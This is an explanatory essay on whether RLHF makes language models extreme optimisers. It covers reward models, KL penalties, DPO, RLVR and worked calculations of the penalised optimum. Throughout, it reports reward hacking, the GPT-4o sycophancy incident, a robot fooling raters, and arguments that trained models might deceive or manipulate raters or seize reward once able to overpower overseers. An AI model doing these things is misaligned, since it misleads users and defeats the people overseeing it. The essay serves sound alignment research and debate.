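# Does RLHF make language models extreme optimisers, or shape the behaviour of a general model?

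## How preference training works and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people rate highly. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it on models that summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) then applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time. The resulting model, InstructGPT, followed ordinary written instructions far more reliably than GPT-3, and makers of chat assistants have since built on the same method.

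The effect of RLHF on the underlying model is disputed. One view is that RLHF only shapes how an already general model behaves. Another is that training for reward pushes a model towards extreme pursuit of whatever earned the reward. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what words mean, and the details of the training matter to both.

### From base model to assistant

Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces a response by repeatedly drawing the next token according to these probabilities. Pretraining sets the probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is called a base model.

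A base model given the prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", one of the illustrative prompts in the InstructGPT paper, may list five ideas. It may also write more requests of the same kind, or a forum post by somebody who hates their job, because a web page could plausibly continue in any of these ways. Pretraining does not particularly favour the helpful answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on this new text, so the model learns to predict what a contractor would write after a request. After SFT, the model usually responds to the career prompt with a list of five ideas.

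Some of those lists are better than others, and people find it easier to say which of two lists they prefer than to write a perfect one. So the third step collects comparisons. The SFT model produced four to nine responses to each prompt and a contractor ranked them, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number.

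To get from rankings to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The chance that a person prefers the first response is then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. If one list of career ideas scores one point higher than another, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers it; a three-point lead raises the chance to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the preferences it predicts match the recorded ones as closely as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. Here $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a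 score difference into a probability.

The reward model's score is a noisy estimate of human judgement. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and its reward models predicted the preferred response about 70% of the time when tested on contractors whose rankings were not in the training data.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model against this score. Researchers call the model in this phase the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses with better-than-expected scores more likely and others less likely. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts in this phase and no human labels, because the reward model replaced the raters. Most developers also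 subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, partly to limit overoptimisation, the point at which a rising score no longer indicates better answers.

RLHF is an unusual sort of reinforcement learning. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard version starts with a random policy that acts many times in a changing environment and often collects rewards along the way. RLHF starts with a model that can already do a great deal. An episode usually consists of one prompt, one response and one score for the whole response, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

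Preference training had a large effect on how people rated the outputs. OpenAI's contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a later, simpler method that achieves much the same result as RLHF. The paper showed that the score in the Bradley-Terry formula can be computed from the policy's own probabilities, taken relative to those of the model it started from. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on the comparison pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Preference training covers RLHF, DPO and related methods, whether people or AI systems make the comparisons.

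### How far a model has moved

To say that training pushed a model "hard" or "gently", we need to measure how much the model changed. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy, $\pi$, and the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from which reinforcement learning started. To estimate it, we sample responses from the policy, divide each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios.

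$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the career prompt had only two possible responses, a plain list and a cheerful one, and the reference model produced each half the time. If training made the policy choose the cheerful one 90% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.37 nats; if the policy chose it every time, the divergence would be 0.69. With more possible responses, the divergence can be much larger. If a policy always produced one particular response to which the reference model gave a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats. Extreme optimisation looks like this last case from the outside, because the policy produces outputs that the starting model would almost never have produced.

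The measure depends on the order of the two models, so it is not a true distance. Swapping them in the 90% example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. It also adds up over the tokens in a response, so a shift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. A total in nats is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the responses were.

### Rewards from a checker

Much of the recent evidence about what reward does to language models comes from a second kind of reinforcement learning, which has developed alongside RLHF since 2024. Nathan Lambert and his colleagues named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes it as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model. In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes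 below 20. A program extracts the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77. For a coding task, the program runs the model's code against tests. There is no such check for open-ended requests, such as a request for five career ideas.

The defining difference between preference training and training on tasks with checkable answers is the source of the reward. In preference training, the reward comes from a model that has learned what people tend to like, and the policy can find responses that this model overrates. Checking whether a sum is correct avoids this problem, because the right answer stays the same however long the policy trains on it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had observed that such models were open to reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers did not intend) in large training runs.

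Episodes also tend to be longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model that received reinforcement learning directly on a base model, could use up to 32,768 tokens per response, and later 65,536, mostly to work through a problem. Formally, this is still one prompt and one response. But developers now use the same methods on agents that call tools, read the results and act again, and Lambert mentions episodes of more than 20 turns in *Lecture 10*. In these episodes, the model's earlier actions change what it faces later, as in standard reinforcement learning, and one reward at the end can cover a long chain of decisions.

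Training runs also differ in scale, but the method does not determine that difference. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. The RLVR stage of *Tulu 3* used only about 10,000 prompts.

Developers of RLVR models have also weakened the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting point. DeepSeek kept a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not measure the full distance from the base model. Many other recipes drop the penalty. Lambert lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained without one.

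Current assistants generally receive both kinds of training. DeepSeek-R1, which was prepared for general use, had a final reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps that combined checked rewards for reasoning with learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it found that longer exposure to them could lead to reward hacking. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano also had SFT, RLVR across many environments, and RLHF. In the chapter on reasoning models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that these models still use large amounts of RLHF, and in his lecture he calls the clean split between the two methods useful for teaching but rare in practice. It can therefore be hard to know which part of a finished assistant's training caused a strange behaviour.

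### Three questions inside one phrase

People who argue about whether RLHF leads to extreme optimisation may have any of three things in mind.

People who ask whether RLHF makes language models extreme optimisers may be asking how strongly training changes the model's outputs. A reasonable first measure is the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after training, which can be used without assuming anything about what goes on inside the model.

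People who say RLHF makes language models extreme optimisers may mean that the trained model itself represents some outcome, such as a high rating, and picks its actions because they bring that outcome about. Training selects for score whether or not the model also aims at it. The way to find out whether it does is to observe the model in situations where its usual habits and the supposed aim would lead to different actions.

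People who say RLHF makes language models extreme optimisers may instead mean that training adds ability. Training has created a capability if the base model could not have produced the behaviour with a practical amount of sampling. If it could, and training made the behaviour reliable, that is elicitation. The distinction matters for judging the danger, because a model that pursues a target with new skills is a different problem from one that behaves differently but has the same skills as before.

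An incident from April 2025 shows how the answers can differ. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the model began endorsing nearly anything users told it. The company withdrew the update three days later. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

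Training had evidently pushed the replies a long way towards agreement, though a figure in nats would be needed to say how far. Whether the model pursued users' approval is an open question, because the replies fit a model with a strong habit of agreeing and no aim equally well. Separating the two would require a case in which flattery now reduces approval later. Training probably didn't create a new ability, since flattery is all over the web and a base model can write it on request. Instead, the update made an old behaviour reliable. People could describe this event as "extreme optimisation" and mean a large change in behaviour, the pursuit of approval or a new ability.

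### The two positions

On the first view, preference training shapes a model whose abilities are already in place. Pretraining supplies the knowledge, the skills and the capacity to write like many different kinds of people, and preference training makes some of those behaviours likely and others rare. Rafailov and colleagues describe the task as selecting desired behaviour from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities. In 2016, Yann LeCun similarly compared machine learning to a cake, with learning from raw data as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Holders of this view also cite RLHF's single-response episodes and its penalty for straying from the starting model. They expect a general model with a particular manner, which would not strive for high ratings, just as the base model did not strive to make text predictable.

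On the second view, the starting model matters less than the pressure to score well. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in whichever direction raises the score, and the score only approximates what people want. With enough training, the model produces the outputs that score highest, even if people would dislike them. A stronger version of the view is that training should come to favour a model that has learned what earns reward and acts to get it, as tasks grow more varied and models more capable. Such a model can score well everywhere, while a habit earns reward only in the situations where it happens to work. People who hold this view expect longer episodes and larger training runs to make the problem worse. The KL penalty does little to reassure them, since developers can turn it down whenever it slows progress.

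## The argument that preference training only shapes a general model

The view that preference training only shapes a general model is easier to test once its premises are separate:

1. Most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict text.
2. The training objective holds the policy near the reference model.
3. The reward signal is too small to build a new mind.
4. Training strengthens some dispositions and weakens others, but does not give the model a wish for reward.

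If these premises are all true, an assistant trained with RLHF is a general model with shaped behaviour, not an extreme optimiser. The premises are spread across the work of different writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The researcher Quintin Pope defends most of them, as does an optimistic character in a series of dialogues by Zack M. Davis. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, accepts only part of the argument.

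### The optimists' case

Davis's dialogues are between Simplicia, the optimist, and Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Simplicia's speech about RLHF comes from the comments on the first dialogue, *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), where Davis kept writing her part and a reader took over Doomimir's. The dialogue itself does not discuss RLHF by name.

Simplicia's speech starts with a robot hand that researchers trained from scratch in 2017 to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts through a camera, and the policy learned to put the hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp. Simplicia says she would be very nervous if general AI came from reinforcement learning alone. She worries less about language models because "their capabilities seem to mostly come from unsupervised pre-training rather than RLHF". Developers first fit a function to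 the whole internet, and only then "tweak it a bit".

In the first dialogue, Simplicia gives an example of an ability that comes from text. SayCan, a system that uses a language model to direct a robot, can respond to "I spilled something; can you help?" by having the robot find a sponge, pick it up and bring it over. The model learned from people's writing that this is how they deal with spills. Simplicia also points out that when base models stop imitating people well, for example by repeating one phrase over and over, they stop being useful too, rather than competently pursuing some other goal.

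Simplicia holds the second premise as well. She says the KL penalty means developers are "not pulling the policy too far away from the known-safe baseline". She has no theorem for this and relies on an experiment with summaries, in which raters liked a policy that had moved a little from its starting point and disliked one that had moved a lot. She expects some sycophancy, since training towards what raters want to hear makes a model more inclined to say it. Threatening or bribing raters would be much worse, but she thinks a model would have to move a long way from its starting point to do that.

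Quintin Pope made his case in 2023, in a reply to a podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance at around 5%. He argued that human brains and leading AI systems both learn mainly by prediction, with "a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning" to direct what they have learned. This claim is close to the third premise, but weaker, because a small amount of reinforcement learning might still be enough to create a new aim. The brain is an awkward example for the optimists, because people learn a great deal by prediction and some of them still pursue one ambition for decades.

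Pope's main contribution is to the fourth premise. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that would be rewarded when people looked and sounded happy. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he rejects Yudkowsky's objection because it assumes that a system trained on a reward will try to maximise it. He thinks reward makes a system's thinking more like the thinking that earned reward during training. Whether the system comes to care about smiles, happy people or something else depends on what it was doing when the reward arrived.

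Pope makes a similar point about pretraining. Training pushes language models very hard to predict text, yet a model told that it can influence its future training data chooses whatever suits its role in the prompt, rather than simply the text that would be easiest to predict. He compares this with water, which runs downhill but never digs a lakebed deeper so that it can sink further.

Simplicia argues that RLHF makes a model's behaviour more like behaviour that was rewarded in the past. She avoids heroin because she doesn't want to become an addict, even though taking it would reinforce taking it again. A model could likewise avoid actions that would earn it reward, if training had first made it honest and helpful. Alex Turner's earlier *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the general case against equating reward with a system's goal.

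These arguments don't rule out bad results. Pope advises against rewarding AI systems for bad actions, so that they don't develop unwanted habits, but he concedes that this is hard when the reward comes from a learned model and nobody knows exactly what behaviour it rewards.

### Where Christiano disagrees

Christiano agreed that people overestimate how much RLHF changes behaviour compared with other training methods. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect on the public if OpenAI had used only supervised learning on good dialogues. He cited comparisons between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF, in which RLHF produced a real but modest gain. A critic replied by pointing to Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently received no RLHF. Christiano attributed Sydney's behaviour to poor supervised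 training. The claim about Sydney's training was an outsider's guess, so it is weak evidence about how much RLHF contributes.

He disagrees with the optimists about what the reward teaches. He expects models trained with RLHF to try to produce outputs that people rate highly, including by misleading or manipulating the rater. He also thinks that systems trained to choose high-reward actions will sometimes behave well until they can overpower their overseers, and then seize the reward. He considers the probability of this kind of deception an open empirical question, and thinks the existing arguments make it plausible but don't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

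Christiano supported research on RLHF because he wanted to build the simple version, find out how it failed, and move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge answers they could not judge alone. His support was not a claim that RLHF is safe however capable the model is.

### The case that RLHF is ordinary reinforcement learning

Pessimists can accept that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining. In his course slides, Lambert describes a drawing from December 2022 that shows GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and GPT-3 with RLHF as the same monster holding up a tiny smiley-face mask. The title of Davis's second full dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), refers to this image. People who find the drawing apt agree with Simplicia that RLHF is a small addition, but that alarms them.

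People who think RLHF makes language models extreme optimisers argue mainly that the update rule is the same whether the policy began as random numbers or as a model of the whole internet. If fooling the scorer earns a higher score than doing the task, then training favours fooling the scorer, as it did with the robot hand. On this view, whatever is true of systems trained to maximise reward is also true of models trained with RLHF, and starting from a general model only gives training more capabilities to draw on.

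Doomimir argues that pretraining makes the problem worse, because a model trained on internet text has already learned what people find convincing, which errors they make and how to exploit them. Reinforcement learning from scratch would have to discover this by trial and error, whereas RLHF only has to use it. One reader objected that the argument needs numbers, because the question is how much easier pretraining makes the exploits, and current systems mostly work.

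Simplicia notes that image classifiers can learn well from data with many wrong labels, provided the right label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. She asks why biased ratings should then lead to catastrophe and not to slightly worse performance. Yudkowsky's standard answer is that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a model that faithfully learns their judgements learns the mistakes too. The classifier result doesn't apply when most raters prefer the same wrong answer, because the right label is then no longer the most common one.

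Simplicia asks why GPT-4 doesn't threaten or bribe its raters, given that it can generate the idea. When she asked it for strategies, incentives for mislabelling came seventh on its list of eight. Doomimir replies that threats and empty promises don't work very well. The reader who wrote this reply for Doomimir recalled a Boy Scouts exercise where one person had to get another to open a closed fist. He remembered only two people succeeding. One paid a dollar on the spot, and the other tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over.

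Doomimir therefore expects failures that raters don't notice. A model may repeat a falsehood that raters believe, or invent detailed citations that nobody has time to check. It may recommend something that works now and does damage decades later, as leaded petrol did. An experiment that measures quality by human ratings will miss all of these. He accepts that researchers can still study the problem if they have a better standard than the training labels, which makes his theory testable. OpenAI had such a standard in its work on weak-to-strong generalisation, where a weak model supplied the labels and the researchers knew the right answers.

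Doomimir also disagrees with Simplicia that the KL penalty is reassuring. He argues that the web is full of threats, promises and deception, so a policy can deceive people without producing any output to which the reference model assigns a low probability. He adds that no one has derived any of the optimists' safety claims mathematically from a limit on KL divergence.

His last argument, in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, concerns more capable systems. He compares a language model to a captive alien actress who learns to play an obedient character. Her captors could learn little from her performance about what she would do with more power. A commenter on the piece objected that the comparison assumes what it needs to show, because it puts an agent with its own goals inside the model from the start. Simplicia similarly argues that the actress had drives before she learned the role,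 whereas the model came from fitting a function to data.

Doomimir also argues that a powerful enough planner will find ways to manipulate whoever labels its plans, even if the labeller is a language model. This version of the argument doesn't assume that a hidden agent is playing the model's visible character. How soon the problem matters depends on how developers train their systems, and Doomimir expects customers to demand more autonomy. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, notes that language models seemed nice especially before developers turned to RLVR, so the optimists' evidence may apply best to older assistants.

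### Whether the conclusion follows

The optimists draw conclusions about a model's ability, behaviour and goals, but their premises support some of these conclusions better than others. If ability comes from text prediction, preference training probably adds little ability. If the penalty works, the model's outputs stay fairly close to those of the reference model. The model could still acquire a new aim under both conditions, because pursuing an aim may require no new skill and may affect only a few responses. The conclusion that the model does not pursue reward therefore depends almost entirely on the claim about dispositions.

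Even that claim leaves out a large part of the danger. Doomimir points out that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people's brains don't represent it as a goal. People want food, sex and friendship, and they invented contraception. They don't maximise fitness, just as the optimists say models don't maximise reward, but people still pursue other goals with great determination, and a model could do the same. Pope replies that evolution shaped only the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, while gradient descent acts directly on what a model has learned. Simplicia also thinks evolution's result was less bad than Doomimir makes out, since people in modern cities still eat, make friends and tell stories as their ancestors did. In *The Standard Analogy*, she accuses him of refusing to accept "We train for X and get X" as a step in any alignment plan, when deep learning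 seems to provide many examples of it. Those examples show that training can produce the intended behaviour, but not that it will do so where the people giving the rewards can't tell X from something that resembles it.

Even if training changed little, it may have changed something important. Suppose the reference model deceives the user in 1% of its responses. A policy that always deceives, but keeps the relative probabilities of the deceptive responses, has a divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. If the reference model answers English questions in French once in a million times, a policy that always does so has a divergence of 13.8 nats. The second policy's divergence is three times as large, but it does much less harm. A small divergence is reassuring only if every harmful behaviour was very rare to begin with, which is why Simplicia's phrase "known-safe baseline" matters. Christiano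 points out that people with goals wrote the web, so a model that continues web text already imitates the pursuit of goals.

The premise about the small reward signal has a similar weakness. A system needs a lot of information to learn what people are like, but it may then need very little more to adopt the goal of pleasing them. The optimists' first premise therefore weakens their third, because the more a model has learned from text, the less the reward signal has to add to turn that knowledge to a new goal.

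Evidence could still count against each premise. If a model solved problems after preference training that the base model could not solve in any practical number of attempts, that would weaken the claim that ability comes from text. The penalty would not be holding the policy close if the policy still produced outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. If a few hundred comparisons gave a model one consistent new aim across unrelated tasks, the reward signal would clearly not be too small to matter.

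Researchers could test the claim about dispositions by telling a model that the scoring rule had changed, without training it under the new rule. A model acting from habit should mostly carry on as before, while a model seeking reward should switch at once. They would have to rule out that the model had simply taken the new rule as an instruction. They would also have to observe what the model did, not just what it said. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* includes a transcript in which GPT-4 agrees to be shut down, but a critic responding to it pointed out that the user only types that they need to shut GPT-4 down and never tries to do it.

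## What the penalised training objective aims at

The optimists' second premise is that the training objective keeps the policy close to the reference model. How close depends on the weight developers give the KL penalty, and we can calculate the weight's effect exactly.

Take a single prompt and write $r(y)$ for the reward of a response $y$. A developer who trains with a KL penalty is looking for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

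$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, moving one nat further improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

### Deriving the best possible policy

Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so we can put them under one sum and take out a factor of $-\beta$:

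$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1, as probabilities must. Call their total $Z$ and divide each of them by it:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

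$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So only $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes, and Lambert calls it the reward-tilted reference. DPO starts from the same formula and solves it for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. The unknown $Z$ cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. DPO therefore removes the reinforcement learning loop without changing the target. The target also has the same form for longer episodes.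 *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory, although a real agent can shift only its own actions, not how its environment responds.

Only differences in reward matter, because adding a constant to every reward cancels out in $Z$. A one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ that factor is 2.7, which is also the ratio of people who prefer the higher-reward response to people who prefer the other under the Bradley-Terry model (73% to 27%). At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so if two responses began equally likely, the higher-reward one becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, even though 27% of people would prefer the other.

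### From mild shaping to extreme selection

Suppose the reference model has three possible replies to the request for career ideas. It gives a plain list 70% of the time, a warmer list 29% of the time, and a page of extravagant flattery 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so it badly overrates the flattery.

At $\beta = 1$, we multiply the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. These add up to 1.69, and dividing by that total gives 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. Other values of $\beta$ give very different policies:

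| $\beta$ | Plain list | Warmer list | Flattery | KL from the reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | under 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 4.6 |

With the same reward model and reference model, the user mostly gets one of the two lists at $\beta = 1$, somewhat warmer on average than before, and gets flattery practically every time at $\beta = 0.2$. A developer using the same formula can therefore aim for either the mild shaping that optimists describe or the extreme selection that pessimists fear, depending on $\beta$. Multiplying every reward by five has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by five, so a published value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards.

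We can also ask how large a reward it takes to bring out a rare behaviour. If the reference model produces it with probability $p$, and nearly everything else earns a reward of 0, the behaviour becomes the most likely outcome once its reward exceeds $\beta \log(1/p)$. Take the threats and bribes that Simplicia considered a long way from the starting point. Even if the reference model produces them only once in a million replies, a lead of 0.7 points would pay for them at $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Lambert gives for the Allen Institute's open-instruct training code. (Any particular long reply is extremely improbable, so this comparison makes sense only for a whole kind of reply, such as all threats taken together.)

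The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a response with exactly zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times anything is zero. This offers little protection against bad outputs, because language models give every token at least a tiny probability. Safety therefore depends on how rare the bad outputs are under the reference model and how much reward they would earn.

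### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Here the reference model is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence. Training moves the policy towards the updated distribution, called the posterior.

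If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive, and $\beta = 1$, the best policy is exactly the reference model conditioned on the response being inoffensive. If $\beta = 0.1$, it is the reference model conditioned on ten independent observations that the response is inoffensive.

Korbak and his co-authors used this reading to explain what goes wrong without the penalty, when the objective is just the average reward. Giving any probability to a lower-reward response reduces that average, so the best policy always produces the response with the highest reward, or only the joint winners if there is a tie. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A model that could write a thousand good career lists would keep writing the same one. They cite repetitive or less fluent text from models trained for reward in translation,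 summarisation, dialogue and code.

Their complaint assumes that people want variety, but they concede that someone asking for a translation may want only the best one. They reply that a model with a full range of answers can still show how uncertain it is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is a good framework for the problem. Maximising reward without the penalty produces degenerate text, whereas methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. Korbak and colleagues therefore attribute RLHF's success to matching a target distribution.

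That argument helps the optimists less than it may seem to. The equivalence is algebraic and holds at $\beta = 0.2$ as well as at $\beta = 1$. Overwhelming evidence for a claim makes a reasoner nearly certain of it. Likewise, a policy that flatters 99.9% of the time is a correct Bayesian update on a reward that strongly favours flattery. The paper also notes that its account does not yet explain why, in earlier experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training.

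The Bayesian reading raises another difficulty, because evidence can fit more than one hypothesis. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss the idea that RLHF produces a predictor conditioned on some fact about the text, rather than an agent with goals. Even if it does, they say, the reward doesn't determine which fact. A model trained for helpfulness might continue text as though "This is a very helpful AI" were true, or as though the speaker were "an AI pretending to be helpful", and both earn high reward. They make the same point about a model that produces camera images and earns reward when people find them beautiful. It might come to depict a more beautiful world, or whatever this particular rater likes.

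The formula shows why more training of the same kind might not help. A reference model might be a mixture of characters in which sincere helpers outnumber pretenders by nine to one. If both kinds give the same answers to the training prompts, they earn the same rewards and training multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio stays at nine to one for every value of $\beta$. If the pretenders are better at pleasing raters and earn one point more on each response, then at $\beta = 0.1$ they end up ahead by about 2,400 to one. The KL penalty can't separate the two characters when their outputs are identical, and it favours honesty only if honesty was more common to begin with. This is a logical gap in the optimists' argument, though it gives no reason to think that pretenders are common.

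### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to get high-scoring responses from a language model, and it involves no training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model, scores them and keeps the best. It is a useful point of comparison because it can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of $n$. A response with probability $p$ can be chosen only if it appears among the $n$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $np$.

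Researchers usually give the KL divergence of best-of-$n$ as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 nats for $n = 16$. Many papers treated this as an exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-$n$ always returns the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is accurate when the $n$ samples are very unlikely to repeat, as with long, varied responses.

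With the three career replies, best-of-16 returns the flattery about 15% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 16 samples is flattery. The divergence is 1.3 nats. Best-of-$n$ would need about 660 samples for each reply it returned to match how often the penalised optimum returns the flattery at $\beta = 0.2$, so by this comparison $\beta = 0.2$ is a severe setting for these rewards.

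A policy can diverge only modestly from the reference model on average and still make a rare behaviour far more likely. For example, a policy that gives a one-in-a-million response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model has a divergence of about 1.1 nats, well under the 1.84 nats for best-of-16. Yet it has made that response 100,000 times more likely, whereas best-of-16 could make it at most 16 times more likely.

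The penalised optimum similarly limits how much more likely a response can become only if the reward has an upper bound. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference model, and Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards for this reason. This limit is about 22,000-fold at $\beta = 0.1$ and 485 million-fold at $\beta = 0.05$, so a bounded reward guarantees little unless $\beta$ is fairly large.

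### Rewards that only pass or fail

With the pass/fail rewards common in RLVR, a small $\beta$ has a different effect. All correct answers have the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of wrong answers also goes to zero, while correct answers keep their relative probabilities. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the filtered model, because sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong answer would produce the same distribution.

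The filtered model's divergence from the base model is $-\log$ of the base model's pass rate. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, the divergence is 2.3 nats; at a pass rate of 1%, it is 4.6. It becomes extreme only when the base model almost never succeeds. Reducing $\beta$ further can't push the target's divergence above this value. With a pass/fail reward, the objective's most extreme target is a model that always does what the base model sometimes did, which is much less alarming than a model that always gives the single highest-scoring response.

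However, a filter keeps whatever the checker accepts. If the base model solves a coding task properly 5% of the time and tricks the tests 0.05% of the time, the filtered model cheats in about 1% of its answers.

Dymetman also shows that $\beta$ is a poor way to specify what a developer wants. To reach a pass rate of 90%, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the base model starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. He suggests that developers choose the pass rate they want and calculate $\beta$ from it.

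### What real training reaches

All of this describes the best possible policy, and real training may stop well short of it. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that the policy produces, and a reply with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly never appear in a run the size of InstructGPT's. The policy could still learn to produce such a reply gradually, if each small change made similar replies more common.

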